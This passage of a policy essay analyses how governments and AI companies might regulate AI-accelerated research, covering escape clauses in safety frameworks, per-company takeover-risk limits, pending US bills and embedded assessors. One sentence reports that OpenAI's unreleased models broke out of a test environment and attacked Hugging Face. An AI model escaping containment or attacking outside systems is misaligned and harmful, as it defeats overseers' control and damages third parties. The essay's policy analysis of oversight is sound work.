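If a rival's safeguards rated 4 on some scale and OpenAI's rated 10, the clause would let OpenAI lower its own to 5 but not to 4. OpenAI's public summary of the clause mentions only a rival that "releases" a high-risk system, whereas the framework also covers one that develops such a system without releasing it. The broader wording may make little difference, because OpenAI would find it hard to confirm rigorously what a competitor was running in private.

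OpenAI's internal safety advisory group also considers the "baseline risk from other deployments" in its ordinary decisions about whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI could therefore give some weight to a rival's carelessness without invoking the special clause or meeting its three conditions.

When OpenAI introduced this framework in April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk. Experts were split over the changes.

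Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It set no conditions like OpenAI's for deciding when that would be the case.

### Everyone waiting for everyone else

Critics object that if every company makes its safeguards depend on its rivals', all of them can wait for someone else to act first. How serious this is depends on where the companies start. Suppose two developers each promise strong safeguards once there is strong evidence that the other has them. If both start with weak safeguards, neither ever has to improve. But if each instead promises strong safeguards unless it can confirm that the other's are weak, two developers that start with strong safeguards will keep them.

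Williams and Freund describe Anthropic's rewrite as a switch from the second arrangement to the first. The original 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer heading for imminent catastrophe. The next major version also let Anthropic loosen them if any developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Both versions started with demanding requirements that Anthropic could lower. The current policy starts with weaker requirements, and Anthropic adds stronger ones if other companies adopt them too or if it has a clear lead.

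The change matters most when companies don't know what their rivals are doing internally, which is nearly always. Without good evidence about them, OpenAI has to keep its safeguards at their current level, because it can't confirm that anyone else's are weaker. Anthropic, in the same position, has no commitment to raise its own. OpenAI's clause is stronger here, but its first condition carries a risk. Williams and Freund warn that an escape clause gives a company a reason to argue that it is adding little risk, even when it isn't.

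Some critics don't consider these policies commitments at all. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter argued that a company hasn't committed to pausing if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. Others objected that Anthropic employees had told them the old policy was binding. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion about OpenAI's policy in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*. A developer can also compare well with its competitors on safety and still be unsafe, because "reality does not grade on a curve," as Mowshowitz put it in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*.

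Karnofsky replies that a voluntary pause was never a core goal. He helped METR develop the idea of these policies in 2023, and METR's introduction to them already included an escape clause. A company could keep scaling if others were creating unacceptable risks, but only after it had exhausted the alternatives, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would also have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe. Karnofsky now thinks this language was too optimistic about capability tests and politicians.

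Williams and Freund are fairly sympathetic to Anthropic. They think the collective-action problem is real, and they prefer an open admission to a promise that the company would probably have broken. But they argue that if only common rules can solve the problem, Anthropic should be campaigning harder for them. A government that bound every frontier developer within its reach at once would remove those companies' main excuse for these clauses.

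### Should slower developers pay?

Binding everyone also raises a fairness problem. In case (a), four companies at 1.2x would take on duties because a fifth is at 4.0x. Those duties could be expensive. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the inference it monitors. Security work has a large fixed cost, so it is a greater burden for a small company. Anthropic recommends that whoever decides which developers must make a safety case should try to spare smaller ones unnecessary work.

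A duty that binds every developer can also protect the company that triggered it. If everyone has to stop when the leader crosses the threshold, the leader keeps its lead for as long as the stop lasts. A struggling follower might even want to cross the threshold, because reporting a 2x speedup could slow the companies ahead of it.

Binding every developer when one appears to cross also means that a false alarm burdens more developers. If there are five developers, each with an independent 5% chance of a false alarm per round of measurement, a rule that binds only the developer that appears to cross wrongly burdens an average of 0.25 developers per round. A rule that binds all five when any one appears to cross wrongly burdens an average of 1.13, about 4.5 times as many.

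The reply is that developers should be asked to prepare before a threshold is crossed, because new methods can spread within months. A developer at 1.2x today may speed up before it has had time to get ready. In *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) report the conclusions of a 20-person workshop and estimate that most safety practices take more than two years to prepare. They treat their thresholds as deadlines. Before AI can dramatically speed up the development of catastrophic capabilities, every frontier developer should be ready to prevent theft and to warn its home government quickly about new dangers.

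Clymer and colleagues also point out that a stolen model could keep improving after the theft, which makes one company's poor security more harmful. This supports strict security wherever a dangerous model exists, but it is a weaker reason to require the same security of a company whose best model is a year behind.

Slower developers also have a stake in common rules because of the pressure to race. If only the leader has to slow down, each of the others has a reason to speed up and overtake it. A common rule could also make some duties less burdensome. Anthropic recommends that companies under a credible industry-wide regime not be required to treat one another as threats to their model weights, though they would still have to guard against everyone outside it.

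A rule that applies to every company can still burden the fastest one most. Under the AI Futures Project's proposal to keep newly trained models out of AI research for nine months, a company progressing at the baseline rate (1x) would do its research with a model nine months behind its best. At 4x, that model would be behind by three years of baseline progress. The project thinks people who doubt that AI research will accelerate much could accept the rule, because it would have little effect if they are right.

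The project sees another advantage in treating companies alike. A government can't easily use an industry-wide limit on computing power to punish a company it dislikes. Duties that depend on a judgement about one company are easier to abuse.

### Why a limit on each company depends on how many there are

A government could also limit the risk each company creates instead of its pace. In an example from the AI Futures Project, outside assessors estimate each company's monthly risk of causing an irreversible AI takeover. The example assumes three frontier companies and the project's 18-month transition from automated coding to AI that outperforms top experts. At full speed, the total risk in the example is 75%. The project supposes that regulation could cut this to about 40% while keeping the US ahead of China, and calculates that each company could then create a risk of roughly 1% a month.

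Three companies over 18 months make 54 company-months. If the risks are independent, the combined risk is

1 − 0.99^54 ≈ 42%

The project acknowledges that this is enormous. For comparison, US aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight hour.

The same limit allows a very different total if the number of companies changes:

| Companies | Combined risk at 1% a month each | Monthly limit that keeps the total at 40% | Risk added by one company, given the others |
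|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 2.8% | 17 points |
| 3 | 42% | 0.94% | 12 points |
| 5 | 60% | 0.57% | 8 points |
| 10 | 84% | 0.28% | 3 points |

No company can work out a safe limit for itself without knowing how many others there are. A regulator that limited each of three companies to a 1% risk per month would have to tighten the limit for all of them when a fourth reached the frontier. It would also have to consider how long the transition lasts. If regulation lengthened the transition from 18 months to 30, three companies at 1% a month would reach a combined risk of 60%.

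The last column shows a problem with marginal-risk arguments, which give each company a better excuse as the world becomes more dangerous. Every company in the table has the same 17% chance of causing a catastrophe over the 18 months. With ten of them, each can truthfully claim to add only about 3 percentage points to the total risk, because the other nine would probably cause a catastrophe anyway.

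(Independence is a strong assumption. If all the companies relied on the same flawed safety method and would fail together, the combined risk would be closer to 17% however many there were.)

The project's figures can also be used to compare binding one company with binding three. In the middle column below, the three companies share the 75% risk evenly, and each creates a risk of about 2.5% a month. In the right-hand column, one company has raced ahead and creates a risk of about 6% a month, while the other two create less than 0.8% each.

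| Rule | Combined risk if spread evenly | Combined risk if one company is far more dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 75% | 75% |
| 1% limit on one company (the dangerous one, if there is one) | 67% | 37% |
| That company stops completely | 60% | 24% |
| 1% limit on all three | 42% | 37% |

Binding only one company achieves little when the three are similar. Even if that company shut down, the total risk would be higher than with a moderate limit on all three. When one company is far more dangerous than the others, binding it provides the whole benefit. Extending the limit to the others adds no benefit, but it requires little of them beyond the assessment, since they are already below the limit. These figures assume that the unbound companies don't change their behaviour. If they raced harder once a rival slowed, the results of binding one company would be worse in both columns.

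The AI Futures Project notes that voluntary limits would be fragile because one company's defection could set everyone racing again. Its proposal for the US would let the government relax the limit if China sped up, so the problem of waiting for rivals would reappear between countries.

### A layered design

A regulator can use different combinations for different duties. The design below, with details invented for illustration, uses a 2x threshold throughout and adds duties as the evidence builds.

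| Event | Who has duties | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| One developer measures or expects 2x | That developer | Notify the regulator and admit inspectors |
| Inspectors confirm 2x using different evidence | That developer | Return to 1x until inspectors accept its safety case |
| Inspectors confirm a second developer at 2x, or the frontier trend reaches 2x | All frontier developers | The same safety case and limit on pace |

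Suppose confirmation again takes two and a half months. Developers report from their internal records as soon as they cross the threshold, while the regulator measures the frontier trend over the previous twelve months.

**One developer speeds up alone.** The leader, three months ahead, jumps from 1x to 4x while four rivals run at 1.2x. It gives notice at once, and inspectors confirm the crossing in month 2.5. By then its lead has grown to ten months, so it could stay at 1x for about four years before the others caught up. The frontier trend peaks at about 1.6x, below the 2x at which the rivals would also be bound. If the leader ignored its duty and stayed at 4x, the trend would reach 2x in month 4 and bind everyone, so the frontier threshold is a useful backstop.

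The weak point is the wait for confirmation, because at 4x, a wait of two and a half months allows ten months' worth of progress. The regulator could reduce that progress by asking the developer to hold its largest training run while inspectors work, much as OpenAI chose to do in August.

In a broad rise, five developers start level and speed up as in the earlier example with a three-month delay, so the leader reaches 2x in month 10. Inspectors confirm this in month 12.5, and the leader drops back to 1x. The others reach 2x in month 13, but inspectors don't confirm it until month 15.5, when the duty extends to everyone. Between months 12.5 and 15.5, the followers gain 3.3 months of progress on the leader, erasing its lead.

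The objection about overtaking is fair here. One remedy is to let a second developer's notice bind everyone before inspectors confirm it, provided they have already confirmed the first crossing. The common duty would then begin in month 13, and the leader would lose only about half a month's progress to its rivals.

In a false alarm, a developer whose true multiple is 1.54x might measure itself at 2x and notify the regulator, and inspectors might then spend eleven weeks finding that it hasn't crossed the threshold. If the developer's measurement and the inspection each have an independent 5% error rate, a regulator with five such developers measured every quarter should expect about one false alarm a year, and inspectors should wrongly confirm one about every twenty years. But if inspectors reuse the developers' benchmarks, they could repeat the same mistake at two companies and bind the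 whole industry.

The design also misses case (b), in which all five developers are at 1.9x. Lowering the frontier-trend threshold to 1.5x would catch it, but a lone sprint by the leader would bind everyone after two months, before inspectors had confirmed anything. An extra trigger at a median of 1.5x works better, because the median is 1.9x in case (b) and only 1.2x in the lone sprint. To use it, the regulator would need comparable figures from most of the developers, including those that inspectors had no reason to visit because they had never come near 2x.

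## What do laws and government proposals count, and who could see the data?

No law in force measures research speedup. Legislators have mostly measured the computing power that goes into a model and the money its developer earns or spends. A draft bill in the US Congress comes closest, because it would let a regulator limit how fast capabilities grow. A frontier-wide threshold would also need data that nobody has, since outside assessors have published a figure for the pace of research at only one developer.

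### Laws in force

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties, including sending the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They must send these summaries every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

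A company could meet that duty without mentioning that the pace of its research had doubled. IFP notes that neither SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act requires any disclosure specific to automated research. Neither law would have required OpenAI to disclose the July incident in which its unreleased models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. SB 53 protects whistleblowers, which could help an employee who reasonably believes that automated research has become a catastrophic danger. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

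The European Commission published its code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter covers models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure. The code lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities developers should consider when identifying risks, but it doesn't specify a speedup multiple. Signatories also have to estimate when they will have a model in a higher risk tier, so a research speedup might show up in Europe as successive forecasts with earlier dates.

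At the federal level in the US, Executive Order 14409 provides for a voluntary review of frontier models before release. In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Sen. Gillibrand, 2026), senators asked for a statutory framework instead. A review before release comes late for tracking research speedup, because a developer can use a model for research as soon as it works. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it.

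### Bills before Congress

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning, and sorts the developers of such models by size. A developer is "large" if, over the previous 36 months, it had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For a "very large" developer, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending.

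Under the proposed FRONTIER Act, a large developer would have to publish a safety framework, pay for a yearly audit and report serious incidents within 72 hours. It would also send the Commerce Department confidential reports on catastrophic risk from internal use. Very large developers would need assessments from verifiers that the department licenses. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, gives the maximum penalty as $1 million per violation per day. The LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace* adds that the bill would create the first federal registry of frontier developers, open to the public.

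Each developer would choose the risk thresholds in its own framework. It could include a speedup threshold, but the definitions don't require one. A developer counts as large only if it exceeds both the revenue and the spending figures, so a company that sold nothing and kept its best model for its own research would not be covered, however fast its research was moving.

The compute test would also weaken as research sped up. In Anthropic's example of doubled progress, algorithms become 27 times as efficient in a year. A model that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 3.7 × 10^24 a year later, far below the threshold. The biggest new models would still be covered, but a smaller developer could build today's frontier model without legally becoming a frontier developer. The bill tells the Commerce Department to consider gains in algorithmic efficiency when it reviews the threshold,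 but only allows it to raise the threshold, even though greater efficiency is a reason to lower it.

The AI Incident Reporting Act, from June 2026, has the trigger closest to a research speedup among the federal bills that IFP reviews. A developer would have to report any model in internal use that has shown, "when unprompted", that it can "materially accelerate or automate" AI research. The bill sets no multiple or baseline, and two companies could easily disagree about what "materially" means. Read literally, "when unprompted" also excludes a model that speeds up research because researchers told it to, which is how nearly all of the speedup so far has come about.

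*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares two stronger proposals, which appeared around the start of December, with a revised FRONTIER Act, which sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies to test models before both internal use and release.

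The SAFE draft would also let CAISI, the government centre that tests AI models, make companies "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". It could limit the inputs to development too, or require a given level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

The duty to "adhere" falls on companies, so the limit most naturally applies to each company's own growth. But a limit on growth differs from a speedup threshold. Suppose CAISI capped growth at 18 points a year on a capability index. A developer that had always gained 20 points a year would break the limit without having sped up. Another that went from 5 points a year to 15 would have tripled its pace and stayed within the limit. The advantage of such a cap is that CAISI would not need to agree a baseline with anyone or work out how much of the growth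 came from AI. CAISI could also set the limit as a multiple of each company's earlier pace, which would make it an any-developer rule.

Most of the SAFE draft's measures would start 18 months after it became law. In that time, a developer at 2x would make three years of ordinary progress, and one at 4x would make six. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, the limits could begin in July 2028. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that AI research will be fully automated by 2028. The power to issue emergency orders would start almost at once. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes that power as a way to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", but the models of a company at 2x might not pose one.

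### Proposals to pace the frontier

In a July 2026 letter, AI company employees asked for tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter doesn't specify a speedup multiple or a baseline, and IFP points out that many different policies would satisfy it. AI Futures Project takes pacing to mean controlling when AI above a given level of capability is developed within a jurisdiction. This definition concerns the frontier trend among one country's developers. Anthropic slowing down would not pace the US frontier if OpenAI still reached the given level on the original date.

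IFP's if-then proposal would instead apply thresholds to research activities. For example, a threshold might cover AI systems that design experiments without human review, whichever company runs them. IFP lists activities "above a certain speed" as one possible target, so the proposal could include a speedup threshold. IFP wants CAISI to write the thresholds in advance, with advice from developers, chip companies and outside assessors. It doesn't think today's automation justifies putting them into effect, but it thinks much of the proposal's value is in getting government and industry to plan together for a sudden acceleration.

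Dario Amodei proposes a waiting period that doesn't require measuring a speedup. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he called for slower gains in capability so that work on preventing risks could keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he set out five principles for legislation, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Under this limit, a developer with a much stronger new model would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version of the wait.

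The wait would matter more as research got faster. If building the next model takes six months, a wait of 60 to 90 days lengthens the cycle by a third to a half. If it takes one month, the cycle becomes three to four times as long. However fast research became, a 60-day wait would limit a developer to about six cycles a year, and a 90-day wait to about four. Its researchers could still use the previous model during the wait, so their work would slow but not stop.

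The wait would apply to every frontier developer all the time, so nobody would have to decide whose pace had exceeded a threshold. The difficulty would be defining "much stronger". If a regulator set it at 5 index points above the previous model, a developer could advance in steps of 4 and never wait. Measuring each new model against the last one that had gone through the wait would prevent this.

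This table sorts the laws and proposals by what they count:

| Instrument | Status | Unit | Place for a research speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Law | Developer, identified by training compute | None |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary, supports a law | Model | Automated research is a capability to consider |
| Executive Order 14409 | In force, voluntary review | Model | None |
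| FRONTIER Act, July text | Bill | Developer, identified by compute, revenue and spending | Only if a developer chooses one |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Bill | Model | "Materially accelerate", with no multiple |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | Model | None |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Developer | Limits on growth in capabilities |
| Amodei's plan | Proposal | Each developer's new models | A fixed wait instead of a measured speedup |
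| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | Open letter | Frontier | No figure |
| IFP's if-then thresholds | Proposal | Research activity | Possible, with thresholds left to CAISI |

Only the open letter takes the whole frontier as its unit.

### The case for regulating developers

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, makes the strongest argument against basing a law on models. It proposes applying frontier AI law to large developers as organisations. US law already treats banks and insurers this way, partly because their risky products change too quickly for product-specific rules to keep up.

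Their main example is SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that set its threshold at 10^26 operations of training compute. In September 2024, the same month the governor vetoed the bill, OpenAI released a preview of o1 and a smaller version, o1-mini. The smaller model was almost certainly below the threshold, but it could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Much of its ability came from the time it spent working on each question, which a training compute threshold doesn't count.

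Automated research makes the problem worse. Suppose a developer uses a model above the line to discover a more efficient design, then trains a new model that falls below it. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the law should cover the new model because a covered one helped to invent it. The same question arises if human researchers did half the work, and again for the model after that. These questions don't arise under a law that applies to the developer, because the developer is still covered.

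The argument also applies to a speedup threshold, with little change. The pace of progress is a property of a whole organisation, including its staff, chips and series of models, whereas capabilities are a property of a single model. A speedup multiple therefore doesn't fit naturally in a law about models, but a law about developers could require each one to report its pace.

Such a law would need two thresholds. Developers would have to measure their speedup once their yearly spending on AI research passed the first, a trigger for coverage that Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest. They would take on stronger duties once their speedup passed the second. With separate thresholds, a developer would start reporting while its pace was still ordinary, which would give the regulator a baseline. If the law applied only once a company reached 2x, the regulator would have to reconstruct the earlier pace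 from whatever records the company had kept.

Spending is also a proxy, and automation could make it less reliable. A small company that learned to automate research cheaply might quadruple its pace and stay below the spending threshold. A regulator could catch some of these companies by also covering any developer whose released model was within, say, six months of the state of the art, but this would miss a company that released nothing.

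Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten US companies at the frontier, few enough to assess one by one. A law would have to impose reporting duties and fines on individual companies, but it could still use a frontier-wide figure as a trigger. Someone would then have to collect and combine the companies' figures.

### Who could calculate a frontier-wide figure?

Anyone can follow the frontier trend in released models, as Epoch AI does, but this leaves some things out. For example, IFP reports that by August 2026, Anthropic's own benchmarks showed its Mythos models on a steeper trend, while Epoch AI's showed no recent speedup. Finding out whether research has sped up inside several companies requires access to each of them.

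Assessors have begun to get access to the data. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR staff had access similar to employees', and compared them to bank examiners who work inside a bank. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. They publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Each works within an agreed scope, which may not include measuring OpenAI's pace.

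METR is the only assessor included in both arrangements, so it is the obvious candidate to compare the two companies. It plans to combine assessments of single developers into industry-wide ones. So far it has published one acceleration assessment, which covers Anthropic. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI would all have to give it access before it could compare the five large US developers.

Redaction makes it harder to combine developers' figures. An assessor with access to two rivals' data has to keep each one's secrets from the other, and an average doesn't hide much when the group is small. With Anthropic's figure public at 1.9x, a published mean of 1.7x for Anthropic and OpenAI would reveal that OpenAI was at 1.5x. In a group of five, a company that knew its own figure was 2.2x could work out from a mean of 1.56x that the other four averaged 1.4x. Some developers might pay to know that.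 A regulator could publish only whether the average had crossed the threshold, but then outsiders would have to trust its arithmetic.

Government pressure may widen access. Amodei notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence encouraged embedded evaluators across the industry, and Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. A safety audit doesn't have to measure the pace of research, but an auditor already inside a company could collect figures on it with little extra work.

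People disagree about how much of this should be compulsory. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and a coalition of other groups told the Senate that voluntary transparency would "reach only as far as tech companies will allow" and asked for mandatory, independent audits. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) similarly wants a law that puts independent monitors in every AI company.

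IFP would require companies to disclose how they manage the risks of automated research, but would let them choose whether to publish most data about the research itself. Its list of what companies should share includes how fast their models are improving, what is driving the improvement, how they divide their compute and how far their internal models are ahead of public ones. Those data would be nearly enough to calculate a speedup figure, but companies would have the least reason to publish them when the figure is embarrassing.

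CAISI is the government body most likely to collect the data. IFP wants it to have at least $84 million a year and 184 staff, some of whom would work inside the companies. Measuring all seven US developers that IFP names as advisers on CAISI's guidelines would take about 18 people, or a tenth of that staff, if it took as much staff time per developer as METR's work at Anthropic. The government could also collect the data through the confidential reports in the FRONTIER Act, which already cover risks from internal use. Congress could require each developer to include its pace in those reports, measured by a common method. Without such a method, CAISI would have to average measures that aren't comparable, such as loss curves and staff surveys.

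### Starting with one willing company

An any-developer rule can begin before most of this exists. Suppose there are five developers, and the first to admit an assessor turns out to be at 2.2x. The other four are really at 1.4x, but until they admit assessors too, a regulator knows only that each is somewhere between 1x and 4x. If the measured multiples add up to S and k developers remain unmeasured, the mean lies between

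(S + k) / 5 and (S + 4k) / 5

| Developers measured | Lowest possible mean | Highest possible mean | Has the mean reached 2x? | Has any developer reached 2x? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.24x | 3.64x | Unknown | Yes |
| 2 | 1.32x | 3.12x | Unknown | Yes |
| 3 | 1.40x | 2.60x | Unknown | Yes |
| 4 | 1.48x | 2.08x | Unknown | Yes |
| 5 | 1.56x | 1.56x | No | Yes |

One assessment can settle the any-developer rule, but the average rule requires assessing all five companies. A single company can therefore keep the average rule from ever being settled by refusing access.

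The advantage applies only to showing that some company has reached the threshold, which can take just one willing company. If the first company had been at 1.4x, the regulator could not have concluded that nobody had reached 2x. Showing that would take as many assessments as calculating an average.

Relying on volunteers can also penalise them. A company that lets METR inspect it can be found to have crossed a threshold, while a rival that refuses inspection can't. One of IFP's tests for any policy is that it shouldn't systematically disadvantage more cautious companies. Starting with voluntary measurement passes that test if crossing the threshold leads only to reports and further inspection, but not if the volunteer has to slow down while its rivals carry on. Measurement would therefore have to become compulsory before any restraint does.

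### Developers abroad

Governments can't enforce measurement requirements outside their borders. The FRONTIER Act defines developers to include companies in "foreign commerce", which could cover a Chinese company with American customers. But US officials can't place an inspector in Moonshot AI's offices in Beijing, and a company that disliked the terms could leave the US market and continue its research at home. The EU has the same difficulty. When the Commission listed the code's signatories in August 2025, the list included no Chinese developers, and Meta had refused to sign.

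This matters most for an average. Suppose all five US companies in the table have now been measured, with a mean of 1.56x, and three Chinese developers are added. If each Chinese developer could be anywhere from 1x to 4x, the mean for all eight lies between 1.35x and 2.48x. Even if every US company cooperated fully, the regulator couldn't tell whether the average had crossed 2x. It could leave the Chinese companies out, but should then call the result a national average.

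An any-developer rule would still work for the companies the regulator could inspect. The regulator would miss a Chinese developer with a 4x speedup, which is a serious gap, but that wouldn't change its findings about other developers.

Outsiders have some evidence about Chinese developers. Several release models that anyone can download, so CAISI and Epoch AI can test them directly and see how fast scores are rising. But those scores are weak evidence of a research speedup, because they leave out unreleased models and can rise through copying alone.

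To monitor foreign developers, IFP wants the NSA, CIA and FBI to set up a joint organisation that would gather information from Chinese companies' executives, research leaders and computer systems, and warn when Chinese development posed an imminent risk. Spies are unlikely to distinguish a 1.9x speedup from a 2.1x one, but they might discover that a company had handed most of its research to AI, which would be enough to suspect a very large speedup. Such evidence is much more useful for a warning about one developer than for calculating a precise average across developers.

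A negotiated exchange of data would be better, and IFP recommends using the US government's AI dialogue with China to prepare for one. A government can use the threat of legal action to keep its own companies honest, but rival countries would each need their own way to check the other's figures. IFP wants CAISI and industry to start building the technology for this, including a data centre whose activity outsiders could fully verify. Verified records of chip use could show how much computing power a Chinese developer was giving to research, but not how much faster that research was going, so applying a speedup threshold would still require access to test results.

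The gap matters less for a US rule if American research drives much of China's progress. The AI Futures Project argues that slowing US developers would slow Chinese ones too. On that view, a regulator that measured only US companies would still capture the main source of acceleration, at least until a Chinese developer automated its own research.
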